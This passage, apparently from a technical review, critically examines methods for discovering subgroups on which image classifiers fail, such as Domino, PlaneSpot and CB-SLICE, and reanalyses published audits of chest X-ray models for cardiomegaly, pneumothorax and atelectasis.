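The missed pneumothorax joined B even though it looked more like the X-rays in A. Domino therefore groups images by error as well as by similarity, so the error rate inside a cluster can greatly exaggerate how often the model fails on images of that kind. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would make the model appear to fail on all such photographs.

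To name a cluster, Domino averages its members' representations and subtracts the average for their most common class. For a cluster of missed pneumothoraces, this removes what pneumothoraces generally share and leaves what is unusual about those in the cluster. Domino then returns the phrase whose representation best matches the remainder. People supply much of the material for this step. For photographs of celebrities, the researchers used about 30 templates such as "a photo of a [blank] woman", and a language model filled in the blanks. They recommend getting the templates from an expert in the field. For X-rays, the candidate phrases were about 160,000 texts from physicians' reports.

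### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on models with known failing subgroups. They started from data with detailed annotations: photographs of celebrities and everyday objects, chest X-rays, and 12-second EEG recordings. For each test they chose a label for the model to predict and a characteristic to define the subgroup, then prepared the training data in one of three ways:

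- Rare subgroup: the subgroup makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- Correlated characteristic: the label and the characteristic tend to occur together, as pneumothorax and chest drains do, and the model fails on cases that break the pattern.
- Wrong labels: between 1% and 30% of the labels in the subgroup are wrong.

They trained a network on each dataset and kept the network if its accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower in the subgroup than outside it. This gave 1,235 networks: 984 for photographs, 221 for X-rays and 30 for EEGs. Domino received each network's predictions and the true labels, but not the characteristic that defined the subgroup.

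The main measure was precision-at-10, the share of the ten cases belonging most clearly to a cluster that came from the planted subgroup. It was calculated for the cluster that matched the subgroup best, and a search succeeded if this precision was above a set threshold. Domino succeeded for 36% of the 1,235 models, and earlier methods for no more than 23%.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated predictions instead of training a network, so that the planted subgroup was the only one with a high error rate. A trained network may fail on other subgroups that nobody has labelled, and a search that finds one of those gets no credit. Average precision-at-10 on the simulated predictions was as follows:

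| Data | Representation learned with text | Best representation learned without text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 57% | about 48% |
| Chest X-rays | 76.5% | 69.5% |
| EEGs | 70% | 53% |

These scores are probably too optimistic for a real audit because the simulated flaws were severe, with sensitivity and specificity both at 40% inside the subgroup and 75% or 80% outside it. Scores were often lower with trained networks. On photographs, representations learned from text did no better than those from a good network trained on images alone, but both outperformed the audited model's own representation by nearly 15 points.

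A much simpler method sorts cases into correct positives, correct negatives, false alarms and missed cases, without using a representation. When the flaw came from a correlated characteristic, this method beat Domino's mixture model on photographs and also scored highly on X-rays and EEGs. This is probably because the missed cases already consist mostly of the failing subgroup. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax mostly misses cases without a drain. Because 176 of the 221 X-ray models had this type of flaw, the medical part of the benchmark provides little evidence about whether clustering improves on a list of errors.

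Domino was more useful for the other two types of flaw, rare subgroups and wrong labels. On photographs with these flaws, its average precision-at-10 was 64%, about twice that of the next-best method. Only 45 of the X-ray models had either flaw.

Domino was worse at naming subgroups than at finding them. On photographs, its first phrase was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of the models, depending on the type of flaw, and the name was among its first ten phrases in 49% to 57%. For X-rays and EEGs, the researchers gave examples but no success rate. In the three EEG examples, a seizure model did poorly on young patients and Domino's phrases mentioned young age. A hospital could have checked patients' ages from their dates of birth.

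### More than one failing subgroup

Most of Domino's tests involved a single planted subgroup, but a real model may fail on several. To study this, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images of shapes, which models classify by whether they contain a square. The researchers mislabelled every training image in one, two or three subgroups, such as images with both a square and a circle. The resulting models were about 99% accurate outside those subgroups and almost always wrong inside them. Because the researchers knew every failing subgroup, they could also count false alarms, which is impossible with ordinary photographs.

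They also introduced PlaneSpot, a method that compresses the audited model's representation of each image to two numbers and adds the model's confidence as a third. It then clusters the images and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large clusters.

Plumb and colleagues compared four methods on 100 SpotCheck models and on 65 models trained on photographs from COCO, a large public collection. Precision-at-10 ignores how much of a subgroup a cluster covers, so they used a stricter test that required a method to return clusters that were at least 80% pure and together covered at least 80% of the subgroup. They lowered both thresholds to 50% for the photographs.

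| Method | Subgroups found, artificial images | False alarms, artificial images | Subgroups found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though the test was easier. They also found a smaller share of the failing subgroups when a model had more of them, often because they merged several into one cluster. Most were worse at finding narrowly defined subgroups, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as zebras. This is a concern for medical audits, where a failing subgroup may be one type of fracture in one type of patient.

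### Searching directly for compact groups

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, tried to measure coherence without labelled subgroups. They link each image to the *k* images with the most similar representations. The manifold compactness of a group is the number of links between its members divided by its size. If *k* is 10, a group scores 10 when it contains all ten nearest neighbours of every member, and close to zero when its members are scattered across the data.

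Their search gives every image a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢlᵢ* + λ Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*

where *lᵢ* is the model's loss on image *i*, and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards errors and the second rewards compactness, with λ setting the balance. The total weight cannot exceed a chosen share of the dataset, and the images with the highest weights form the group. To find another group, the user removes the first and runs the search again.

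Yu and colleagues compared methods on the 886 models that Eyuboglu and colleagues had released publicly. Precision-at-10 was as follows:

| Method | Correlated characteristic | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

The new method improved on Domino by 9 to 11 points. PlaneSpot came last, although it had found the most subgroups in its own developers' tests. The ranking of methods evidently depends on the benchmark. A hospital could not use either table to choose a method for X-rays, since both cover only artificial images and photographs.

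Yu and colleagues also reported that their groups were the most compact, which is unsurprising because their search maximises compactness. Compactness also depends on the representation. A network gives the images in a compact group similar numbers, but a radiologist may not see anything they have in common.

The researchers tried the method on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, using a model that classified patients as ill or healthy. Its accuracy was 91.0% on healthy patients but 63.3% on the group that the search returned, and the sample images they looked at from that group were all side views. For ill patients, accuracy was 45.5% overall and 31.5% in the returned group, and the sample images were all frontal views. The all-frontal sample is less informative than the all-side one because frontal views are common in CheXpert. They made up about 85% of the images in a test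 set drawn from the collection by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. At that rate, five images picked at random would all be frontal 44% of the time. CheXpert also records the view of each image, so an auditor could have compared the two views without clustering.

### Newer tests, with and without named concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four non-medical datasets with known failing subgroups. It reported both precision-at-10 and the share of the whole matching cluster that belonged to the failing subgroup, and the two can differ greatly. One dataset shows land birds and water birds, and models tend to fail when the background doesn't match the bird. For an ordinary network trained on it, 53% of the top ten images in Domino's clusters came from the failing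 subgroups, but only 5% of all images in those clusters did. Someone who looked at the top ten might name the problem correctly, but the cluster's error rate would be almost useless for estimating how often the model fails on birds against the wrong background.

Konforti and colleagues' method, CB-SLICE, scored 78% to 100% on precision-at-10, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then diagnose from those concepts alone. It clusters the model's errors by the concepts involved, so each cluster comes with a description.

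CB-SLICE again depends on a list of variables. The bird models learned from 112 annotated features of birds, plus the background. In all four datasets, the concepts included the characteristics that defined the failing subgroups. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse if the concepts are incomplete. Their results suggest that named variables are very helpful when the list includes the right ones, but don't show how CB-SLICE would find a failure that nobody had thought to name.

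In the most relevant new test for medicine, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted three flaws in chest X-ray models trained on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection with radiologists' reports. A pneumothorax model learned to associate tubes and other devices with healthy lungs, a model for enlarged hearts was trained on few positive side views, and a model for any abnormality was trained with wrong labels on frontal views. The researchers ran Domino's mixture model on representations of the images, the reports, the metadata and combinations of these. They repeated the test 100 times for each flaw, with 300 test images, 60 of them from the failing subgroup.

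| Basis for clustering | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (share of all errors in the subgroup) | 47% | 30% | 67% |
| Images | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Reports | 58% | 74% | 69% |
| Metadata | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Reports and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |

Apart from the first row, the figures are precision-at-10 for the best of up to five clusters, which the researchers could pick only because they knew the answer. Picking the best of five raises the score even if the clustering is no better than random. In the test with devices, the best of five random samples of ten errors would score about 65% on average, higher than any method did. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since some of the five clusters may contain few errors. In the test with side views, the same calculation gives about 47%, so clustering on images (62%) did better than random selection. Clustering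 on metadata scored 91% because the metadata records whether an X-ray is a side view.

Liu and colleagues also looked for words that were more common in the reports and metadata of misclassified cases than in those of correctly classified cases from the same class. They found "tube" and "line" for the first flaw, "lateral" for the second, and "portable" for the third, although the third failing subgroup was frontal views. A reader who knows that portable machines take frontal X-rays can make sense of "portable", but another reader might attribute the errors to the machine.

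Like k-means, all these methods can separate images only if the network represents them differently. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task. The representation may therefore leave out subtle differences in how an X-ray was taken, even if those differences cause the model's errors.

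### Can people tell what a cluster shows?

Benchmarks compare clusters with known answers, but an auditor has to look at a cluster and work out what it means. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer-science students with some knowledge of machine learning could do this. The model they examined recognises objects in COCO photographs and had no planted flaws.

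The researchers chose five objects, including giraffes, trains and broccoli, and collected photographs of each. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 clusters of photographs on which the model tended to miss the object. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more sets by picking at random from photographs where the model had missed the object. Each student saw 12 of the 60 sets, without knowing which method had produced them. For each set, the student looked at the top 20 images, described a group on which the model did poorly, marked the images that matched the description, and rated how hard the description was to write. Three students saw each set, which gave 180 descriptions.

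To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers used CLIP to shortlist photographs that might fit, then selected up to 40 that did. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs of the object. They found at least 15 suitable photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

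| Source of the images | Correct, among descriptions checked | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

The descriptions fitted significantly more images for both methods than for random errors, but only Domino had a significantly higher share of correct descriptions than random errors did. If the test treated all the descriptions as independent, this second difference is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because each student wrote 12 descriptions and three students described each set.

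The percentages also leave out the 44 descriptions that the researchers could not check. The published figures fit 32 correct descriptions out of 44 for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for random errors. Each method had 60 descriptions in total, so the confirmed shares are 53%, 33% and 30%. Some of the unchecked descriptions may have been correct, but an auditor could not act on them without more data. Unchecked descriptions probably concern rare kinds of image, and rare subgroups often matter most in medicine.

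The check was approximate. The researchers took the photographs from the same data the methods had searched, so some may have been errors the students had already seen, which would make the descriptions look more accurate. The result also depended on how CLIP retrieved the photographs. For five trial descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching photographs was 47% with one retrieval method and 30% with another. Still, Domino did better than PlaneSpot, and PlaneSpot better than random errors, in every variation the researchers tried.

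### Where the descriptions went wrong

The students could not have noticed their most important mistake from the images, because a description that fitted nearly every image in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted only a few. Of the descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's clusters that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all those checked. A cluster might consist entirely of giraffes standing near zebras even if the model recognised most giraffes near zebras, because the method had collected the ones the model missed, as in Plumb and colleagues' example.

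Many earlier studies judged a method by whether people could see what the images in a cluster had in common. Johnson and colleagues' result suggests that a visible shared feature is weak evidence that the model fails on images with that feature. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats a cluster only as a source of hypotheses, and describes a tool that tries to collect every example that fits a description, including those the model got right.

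The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. If a hospital asked one person to name each cluster, a colleague would often have named it differently. Several students asked to see more images than the top 20, and one wanted to test a description on other photographs before settling on it.

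Johnson and colleagues caution that experts in a field may read clusters differently from students of machine learning. A radiologist might recognise patterns that a student would miss. But the study's task was otherwise easy. COCO's photographs show objects that a four-year-old could recognise, whereas the difference between two groups of X-rays may be subtle or depend on something outside the image, such as a previous operation. Forty photographs of broccoli on pizza are also much easier to find than 40 X-rays of patients with Paget's disease and a broken hip.

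The 73% success rate therefore doesn't tell us how well clinicians would do, and they might do better or worse. The finding about coherence is more likely to apply to them, because it stems from how the methods choose images rather than from who looks at them. A similar study with X-rays could show whether radiologists would agree with one another more than the students did.

### The work that moves to the end

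Grouping by learned representations does not require people to choose which characteristics to examine or label every image for each one, so it can find a characteristic that nobody would have listed. It still needs a correct diagnosis for every image in the evaluation data to identify which predictions are errors. If the diagnoses are wrong more often for one kind of patient, as with the pneumothoraces without drains in ChestX-ray14, the method may return a cluster of labelling mistakes.

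People also still choose the settings, such as the number of clusters, the size of a group and the weight on errors. Researchers can tune these on a benchmark because they know which subgroups the method should find. An auditor does not know this, and the settings affect the results. Plumb and colleagues found two settings of Spotlight that performed almost equally well on average but differed markedly in how well they found broad and narrow subgroups.

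Most of the remaining work comes after the search, when someone has to work out what the patients in each cluster have in common and check whether the model really fails on such patients. Inspecting 20 images from each of ten clusters requires only 200 images, but checking a suspected characteristic requires far more. If 2% of patients have it, an auditor would need to go through about 10,000 X-rays to find 200 that show such patients, unless reports or another program can narrow down the candidates. Experts do the same kind of labelling when they list subgroups in advance, but here the auditor has to do it only for characteristics that the clusters suggest.

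Automatic descriptions can shorten this work but depend on what people have already written, such as radiologists' reports, phrase templates or lists of concepts. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clusters may have no clear clinical meaning without them. Bissoto and colleagues had more than 80 recorded factors to explain 15 clusters of chest X-rays, but still described seven of the clusters wholly or partly as "unknown".

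## Audits of chest X-ray models on real image collections

When researchers audit a model on a real image collection, they don't know its flaws in advance, as they do in tests where the flaws are planted. They can only check whether the model's performance differs between the clusters that a search returns, and whether the images in each cluster have something in common. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) made both checks on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. In 2026, Bissoto and colleagues extended the X-ray audit, adding the significance tests and cluster sizes that reviewers of the first paper had asked for.

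### Fifteen clusters of chest X-rays

The audited model detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The researchers trained it on 178,684 X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with more metadata. They used another 22,263 images to form the clusters and held out 22,281 more to measure performance. On the test images, the model had a sensitivity of 0.47, a specificity of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.87. These figures imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a model that labelled every image negative would have been about 85% accurate.

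For the search, Bissoto and colleagues used Domino without the true labels, so that a hospital could assign new patients to clusters before knowing their diagnoses. The clusters therefore depend on the CLIP representation and the audited model's predictions.

They compared the 15 clusters with 17 groups that each share one recorded characteristic, such as sex, age band, race or the direction of the X-ray beam:

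| | 15 clusters | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223–4,354 | 711–18,894 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUROC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |

In 11 of the 15 clusters and 8 of the 17 recorded groups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on all other images. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that subgroup discovery reveals gaps that metadata analysis misses.

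Some of the published figures disagree. The highest cluster accuracy is 0.90 in the abstract but 0.92 in the text and table, and the overall AUROC is 0.85 in the text but 0.86 in the table. For patients with a pneumothorax, the table gives an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.91, both above the ranges in the text for recorded groups. The table gives specificities of 0.10 for patients with edema (fluid in the lungs) and 0.03 for patients with lung lesions, but accuracies of 0.80 and 0.92. A model with such low specificity would be wrong about most of these patients, so the two entries are probably false-positive rates. Specificities of 0.90 and 0.97 would fit the accuracies.

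### Why the worst cluster looks so bad

Cluster A5 has both the lowest accuracy and the lowest AUROC, with a sensitivity of 0.984 and a specificity of 0.017. In every 1,000 of its images, about 613 show an enlarged heart, and the model flags 603 of those as well as 380 of the 387 that do not. The model thus called almost all of the images in A5 positive, and the only description Bissoto and colleagues found for the cluster was "positive preds".

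Any cluster made up only of positive predictions has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, however good the model is. Its accuracy is the share of those predictions that are correct, which was 61% in A5. The model's positive predictions were about as reliable across the whole test set, where it flags about 121 of every 1,000 images and is right about 70 of them (58%).

Accuracy across the 15 clusters ranged from 61% to 92%. An auditor could have found a similar range without clustering by splitting the test images into those the model flagged and those it cleared. Accuracy is about 58% on the flagged images and 91% on the cleared ones.

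The AUROC of 0.67 doesn't depend on a threshold, but it may be low partly because A5 contains mainly patients with high scores. The AUROC tends to be lower when risk varies less within a group, as in the comparison of Black and white patients in the opioid study. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* reports that a heart disease model's AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages.

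If 61% of the patients in a cluster like A5 have the condition and a perfectly calibrated model gives every patient in the cluster a risk of at least 50%, the AUROC cannot exceed about 0.68. The audited model may not be well calibrated, so this limit may not apply exactly, but its AUROC of 0.67 is not evidence that it ranks these patients unusually badly. The patients may also be hard to classify for other reasons. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2026) found that X-rays are harder to classify when patients were already likely to have the disease.

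The same effect explains the 2025 paper's most striking result for skin lesions, a cluster of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers on which the model was only 5% accurate. Even if the model recognised every cancer, it must have flagged about 700 of the harmless lesions, so the cluster again consists mostly of positive predictions. The 2025 paper also reports that gaps between clusters grew as the researchers gave predictions more weight in the clustering.

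### Gaps that remain

Looking at flagged and cleared images separately gives a comparison that is less affected by the clustering. The last three columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | With an enlarged heart | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
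| All test images | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 15% | 42% | 9% |
| A5: positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 61% | 39% | too few |
| A0: high BMI, men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 8% | 85% | 8% |
| A9: women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 25% | 46% | 14% |
| A2: side views, otherwise unexplained | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 18% | 48% | 13% |

A9 and A2 still stand out because, among patients whom the model cleared, 14% in A9 and 13% in A2 had an enlarged heart, compared with 9% overall. The condition is more common in both clusters, which explains some of the difference. CheXpertPlus records sex and support devices (tubes, lines and similar equipment), so an auditor could follow up A9 by measuring the model's performance in all women with such devices. A2 is harder to follow up because the model did about as well on side views in general as on frontal views, which means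 something else must distinguish the images in A2.

Bissoto and colleagues worry most about cluster A0. Because the model detected only 10% of its enlarged hearts, they suggest manual assessment for patients like these, men with a high body mass index (BMI). But patients the model cleared in A0 were no more likely than average to have an enlarged heart. Its positive predictions there were less reliable than its negative ones, with about 85% wrong, although this figure is based on only about 20 images. The metadata doesn't support the warning either, since sensitivity was 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for patients with a BMI above 40, compared with 0.47 overall.

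Gaps between recorded groups don't have this built-in problem, because a patient's race or age is fixed before the model makes a prediction. The largest gap was for Black patients, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.89. Their AUROC was 0.86, the same as for all patients, so the model ranked them equally well but flagged more of them at the cut-off of 0.5. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, 2026) likewise argue that who is missed on a chest X-ray depends on the finding, the subgroup and the threshold together, and not only on how well the model ranks patients.

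The comparison also favoured the clusters because each recorded group was defined by a single characteristic, while a cluster can reflect several at once. Searching combinations of the recorded characteristics, as SliceFinder does, would have been a fairer test of what metadata can reveal.

### Describing a cluster with metadata

To find out what the images in a cluster have in common, Bissoto and colleagues built a metadata profile for each one:

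1. For each recorded characteristic, compare its frequency in the cluster with its frequency in all other images. For numbers such as age, compare the averages.
2. Test each difference for significance, with a correction for the number of tests.
3. Keep the significant differences with an effect size of at least 0.3.

For categories, the effect size is Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

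*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The cut-off of 0.3 is modest. If 41% of the other images show women, a cluster needs only 56% women to pass, so a cluster described as "females" could be 44% men. Someone who acted on that label would include many women outside the cluster and miss many men inside it.

The clusters were most strongly associated with how the image was taken, such as front or side view and the direction of the beam, and less strongly with patient characteristics. Of 12 other conditions recorded, only three were associated with any cluster. Edema was associated with the most, seven. The 2025 paper found that clusters of skin lesions matched recorded colour and size well but patients' sex poorly.

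The profiles left seven clusters wholly or partly unexplained, and some clusters with similar profiles performed differently. A1 and A13 both contain side views but differ by six percentage points in accuracy, and A4 and A14 both contain support devices but differ by 24 points in sensitivity. Bissoto and colleagues take such differences as signs of characteristics missing from the metadata, which experts could look for. The differences could also have arisen because the clustering put more positive predictions in one cluster than in the other. Judging by the published figures, the model flagged about 15% of images in A13 and 8% in A1, and about 8% in A4 and 3% in A14. The sensitivity in A4 also has a wide 95% interval, from 0.21 to 0.57.

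It is also unclear whether they had more than 80 recorded factors, because their methods section gives a total of 20 attributes.

### A check with planted marks

The researchers also made a version of CheXpertPlus with two artificial marks, a hospital tag in the corner and bright vertical lines. In the training images, they added each mark to 80% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and 20% of those without. In the test images, each mark was equally common in both groups. The search received no information about the marks, but its clusters separated images with no mark, only the tag, only the lines, and both. An analysis based on only one mark missed most of the gap.

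The test was deliberately easy. If 15% of training patients have an enlarged heart, the share is 74% among images with both marks and 1% among images with neither. A model trained on such data is likely to rely on the marks, and its predictions then help the search separate the images. The 2025 paper repeated the test with weaker links between the marks and the disease, down to 60% against 40%, and again found clusters whose accuracy matched that of the hidden subgroups. At the middle setting, however, one cluster matched none of them. The test shows that the method can find visible marks that drive a model's predictions, but provides little evidence that it can find subtler causes.

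### General or biomedical representations

CLIP learned mostly from everyday photographs, so Bissoto and colleagues repeated the X-ray audit with BiomedCLIP, a similar network trained on biomedical images and text. The range of accuracy was much the same, 0.61 to 0.94. Four of the 15 new clusters were associated with lung diseases, compared with none of the CLIP clusters. One new cluster contained older patients, but none was linked to BMI.

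The worst cluster barely changed with BiomedCLIP. It again consisted of positive predictions, with an accuracy of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.67. We would expect this if the cluster resulted from the predictions, which were the same in both runs. Both runs also produced a cluster associated with pacemakers, which is better evidence of a real difference between the images.

The researchers conclude that a network trained on everyday images is good enough to expose gaps. One reviewer of the 2025 paper objected that similar gaps do not mean the two networks find similar subgroups. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection. The study compared 18 public image networks, including CLIP and BiomedCLIP. For each chest X-ray, the researchers took the ten images with the most similar representations in one network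 and counted how many were also among the ten most similar in another. On average, two networks shared fewer than one of the ten. An auditor who switches networks should therefore expect different clusters.

Two radiologists also judged which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third. No network matched the radiologists' choices significantly more often than chance. X-rays that are close together in a network's representation may therefore share little that matters to a doctor.

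### Retraining on a cluster

Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in cluster A10 and suspected that the model was using them as a sign of an enlarged heart. They retrained it with groupDRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest error, with membership in A10 as the only group label. On 200 test images with pacemaker annotations, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

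This gain of 3.2 points is within sampling error. If half of the 200 images showed an enlarged heart, the standard error of the balanced accuracy would be about 3.2 points, and it would be larger with an uneven split. Because both models classified the same images, a better test compares them only on the images where they disagreed. The gain corresponds to a net improvement of about six images. If the models disagreed on only six and the new one was right every time, the p-value would be 0.03. If they disagreed on 20 and the new one was right on 13, it would be 0.26. Two separately trained networks could easily disagree on 20 of 200 images.

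It is also unclear whether the original model under-performed on pacemaker images. Its balanced accuracy was 70% both on those images and on the whole test set. A10 had the second-lowest accuracy of the 15 clusters (0.76), but its balanced accuracy was about 76% and its AUROC was 0.87, both above the overall figures. Retraining with a random group of the same size instead of A10 would show whether the cluster contributed anything.

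### Chest drains and the gap between men and women

Chest X-ray models perform differently for men and women even when trained on equal numbers of each, and previous work had dismissed breast shadows as the cause. In an earlier audit, *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used clusters to look for another explanation in models trained on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert to detect pneumothorax.

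The researchers clustered patients with and without a pneumothorax separately, using the audited model's representation. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For a patient with a pneumothorax, a predicted risk of 20% scores 0.64 and a predicted risk of 90% scores 0.01. Unlike the AUROC, the Brier score can be calculated for a cluster where everyone has the condition.

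The best and worst clusters contained different shares of patients with chest drains. One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of this difference, but the other results are clear. The model did worst on patients with a pneumothorax but no drain and those with a drain but no pneumothorax. It also gave higher probabilities to patients with drains in both collections, for both sexes, whether or not they had a pneumothorax.

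Among labelled CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Among those with a pneumothorax, about half had a drain, regardless of sex. A model that used only drains to predict pneumothorax would therefore produce more false alarms in men, giving an AUROC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women.

To test this explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared the AUROCs for men and women. The difference was significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not when they made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1). The p-values come from ten rounds of training, apparently tested on the same 972 labelled patients, so they mainly reflect variation between trained models rather than between patients. This is still firmer evidence than a gap between clusters, because the researchers took a possible cause from the clusters and then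 tested it using drain labels that other people had collected.

They repeated the search for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed cables from heart monitors in the images. They labelled 100 images from each of four clusters:

| | Cables in worst cluster | Cables in best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Patients without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

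The model had apparently learned to associate cables with atelectasis. Finding this took 400 labels rather than a fully labeled collection, but someone still had to notice the cables. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may explain the sex gap for atelectasis, but they did not repeat the balancing test they had used for drains.

Labels can be unreliable even for objects as visible as drains. Olesen and colleagues found drains in fewer than half of the pneumothorax cases they studied in ChestX-ray14, compared with 80% in the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled. Olesen and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of labels disagree significantly, and note that their own set excluded images on which the labellers could not agree.

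### Clustering by image frequency

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, published in July 2026 by researchers at the company AZmed, is an attempt to find failures that learned representations may miss because they leave out differences in how an image was taken. The researchers instead describe each image by its frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to broad shapes such as the outline of the lungs, and high frequencies to edges, fine texture and noise. The method works as follows:

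1. Shrink each image to a height of 224 pixels and crop all images to the same size.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency is present in each direction.
3. Average over all directions, leaving one number per frequency. The list of these numbers is the image's profile.
4. Calculate the distance between two profiles as 1 minus their correlation, and cluster images whose profiles are close.

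The correlation compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their overall strength. The distance between the profiles (8, 4, 2) and (16, 8, 4) is zero because the second is twice the first. The profile (8, 4, 4) has relatively more high-frequency content, and its distance from both is about 0.05.

The researchers trained models for three conditions on CheXpert and tested them on that collection and three others. They first measured how much the AUROC varied between clusters and compared this with the variation between random groups of the same sizes and with the same mix of positive and negative cases. The AUROC varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random groups for every condition and every number of clusters from two to ten, in some cases nearly twice as much. This control makes the result more convincing than a simple range of accuracies would be. Unlike in A5,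 the clustering did not use the model's predictions, so it did not guarantee gaps in performance.

They then used a method that merges similar images step by step, and pooled every cluster of fewer than ten images into one group of outliers. The table shows the AUROC on all test images, followed by the AUROC on the outliers:

| Condition | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 0.85 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
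| Atelectasis | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.74 → 0.53 | 0.78 → 0.74 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.79 → 0.66 | 0.84 → 0.65 |

The AUROC was lower on the outliers in seven of the nine tests. It fell by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.025 and 0.032 for outliers found by two established methods. The reported averages (0.103, 0.077 and 0.053) ignore whether the AUROC rose or fell, so a rise also counts as a success. On CheXpert, where the models were trained, the outliers did not stand out.

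Some of these differences could be due to chance if the groups were small. If an outlier group had 40 images, half of them with the condition, its AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the average absolute difference would be about 0.06 even without a real gap. The large drops for all three conditions in MIMIC-CXR are less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers also compared their worst group for pleural effusion in ChestX-ray14 with groups defined by recorded age, sex and view. The worst group had an AUROC of 0.645, while the recorded groups had AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863. The worst group's AUROC matches that of the outliers in the table above, so it appears to be made up of the images that fit no cluster, pooled together. These images have in common only that they resemble few others. The researchers found no visible or demographic characteristic that readily explained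 the poor performance, so a hospital could flag such images automatically but could not describe them to its staff.

### Do learned representations discard what matters?

The spectral study did not search the same images using learned representations, so it does not show that such a search would have missed these failures. Other evidence suggests that representations retain much information about how an image was taken. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that the neighbours that two networks agreed on depended more on the source collection and the view than on the medical findings. In Bissoto and colleagues' audit, the view was among the characteristics most strongly associated with the clusters.

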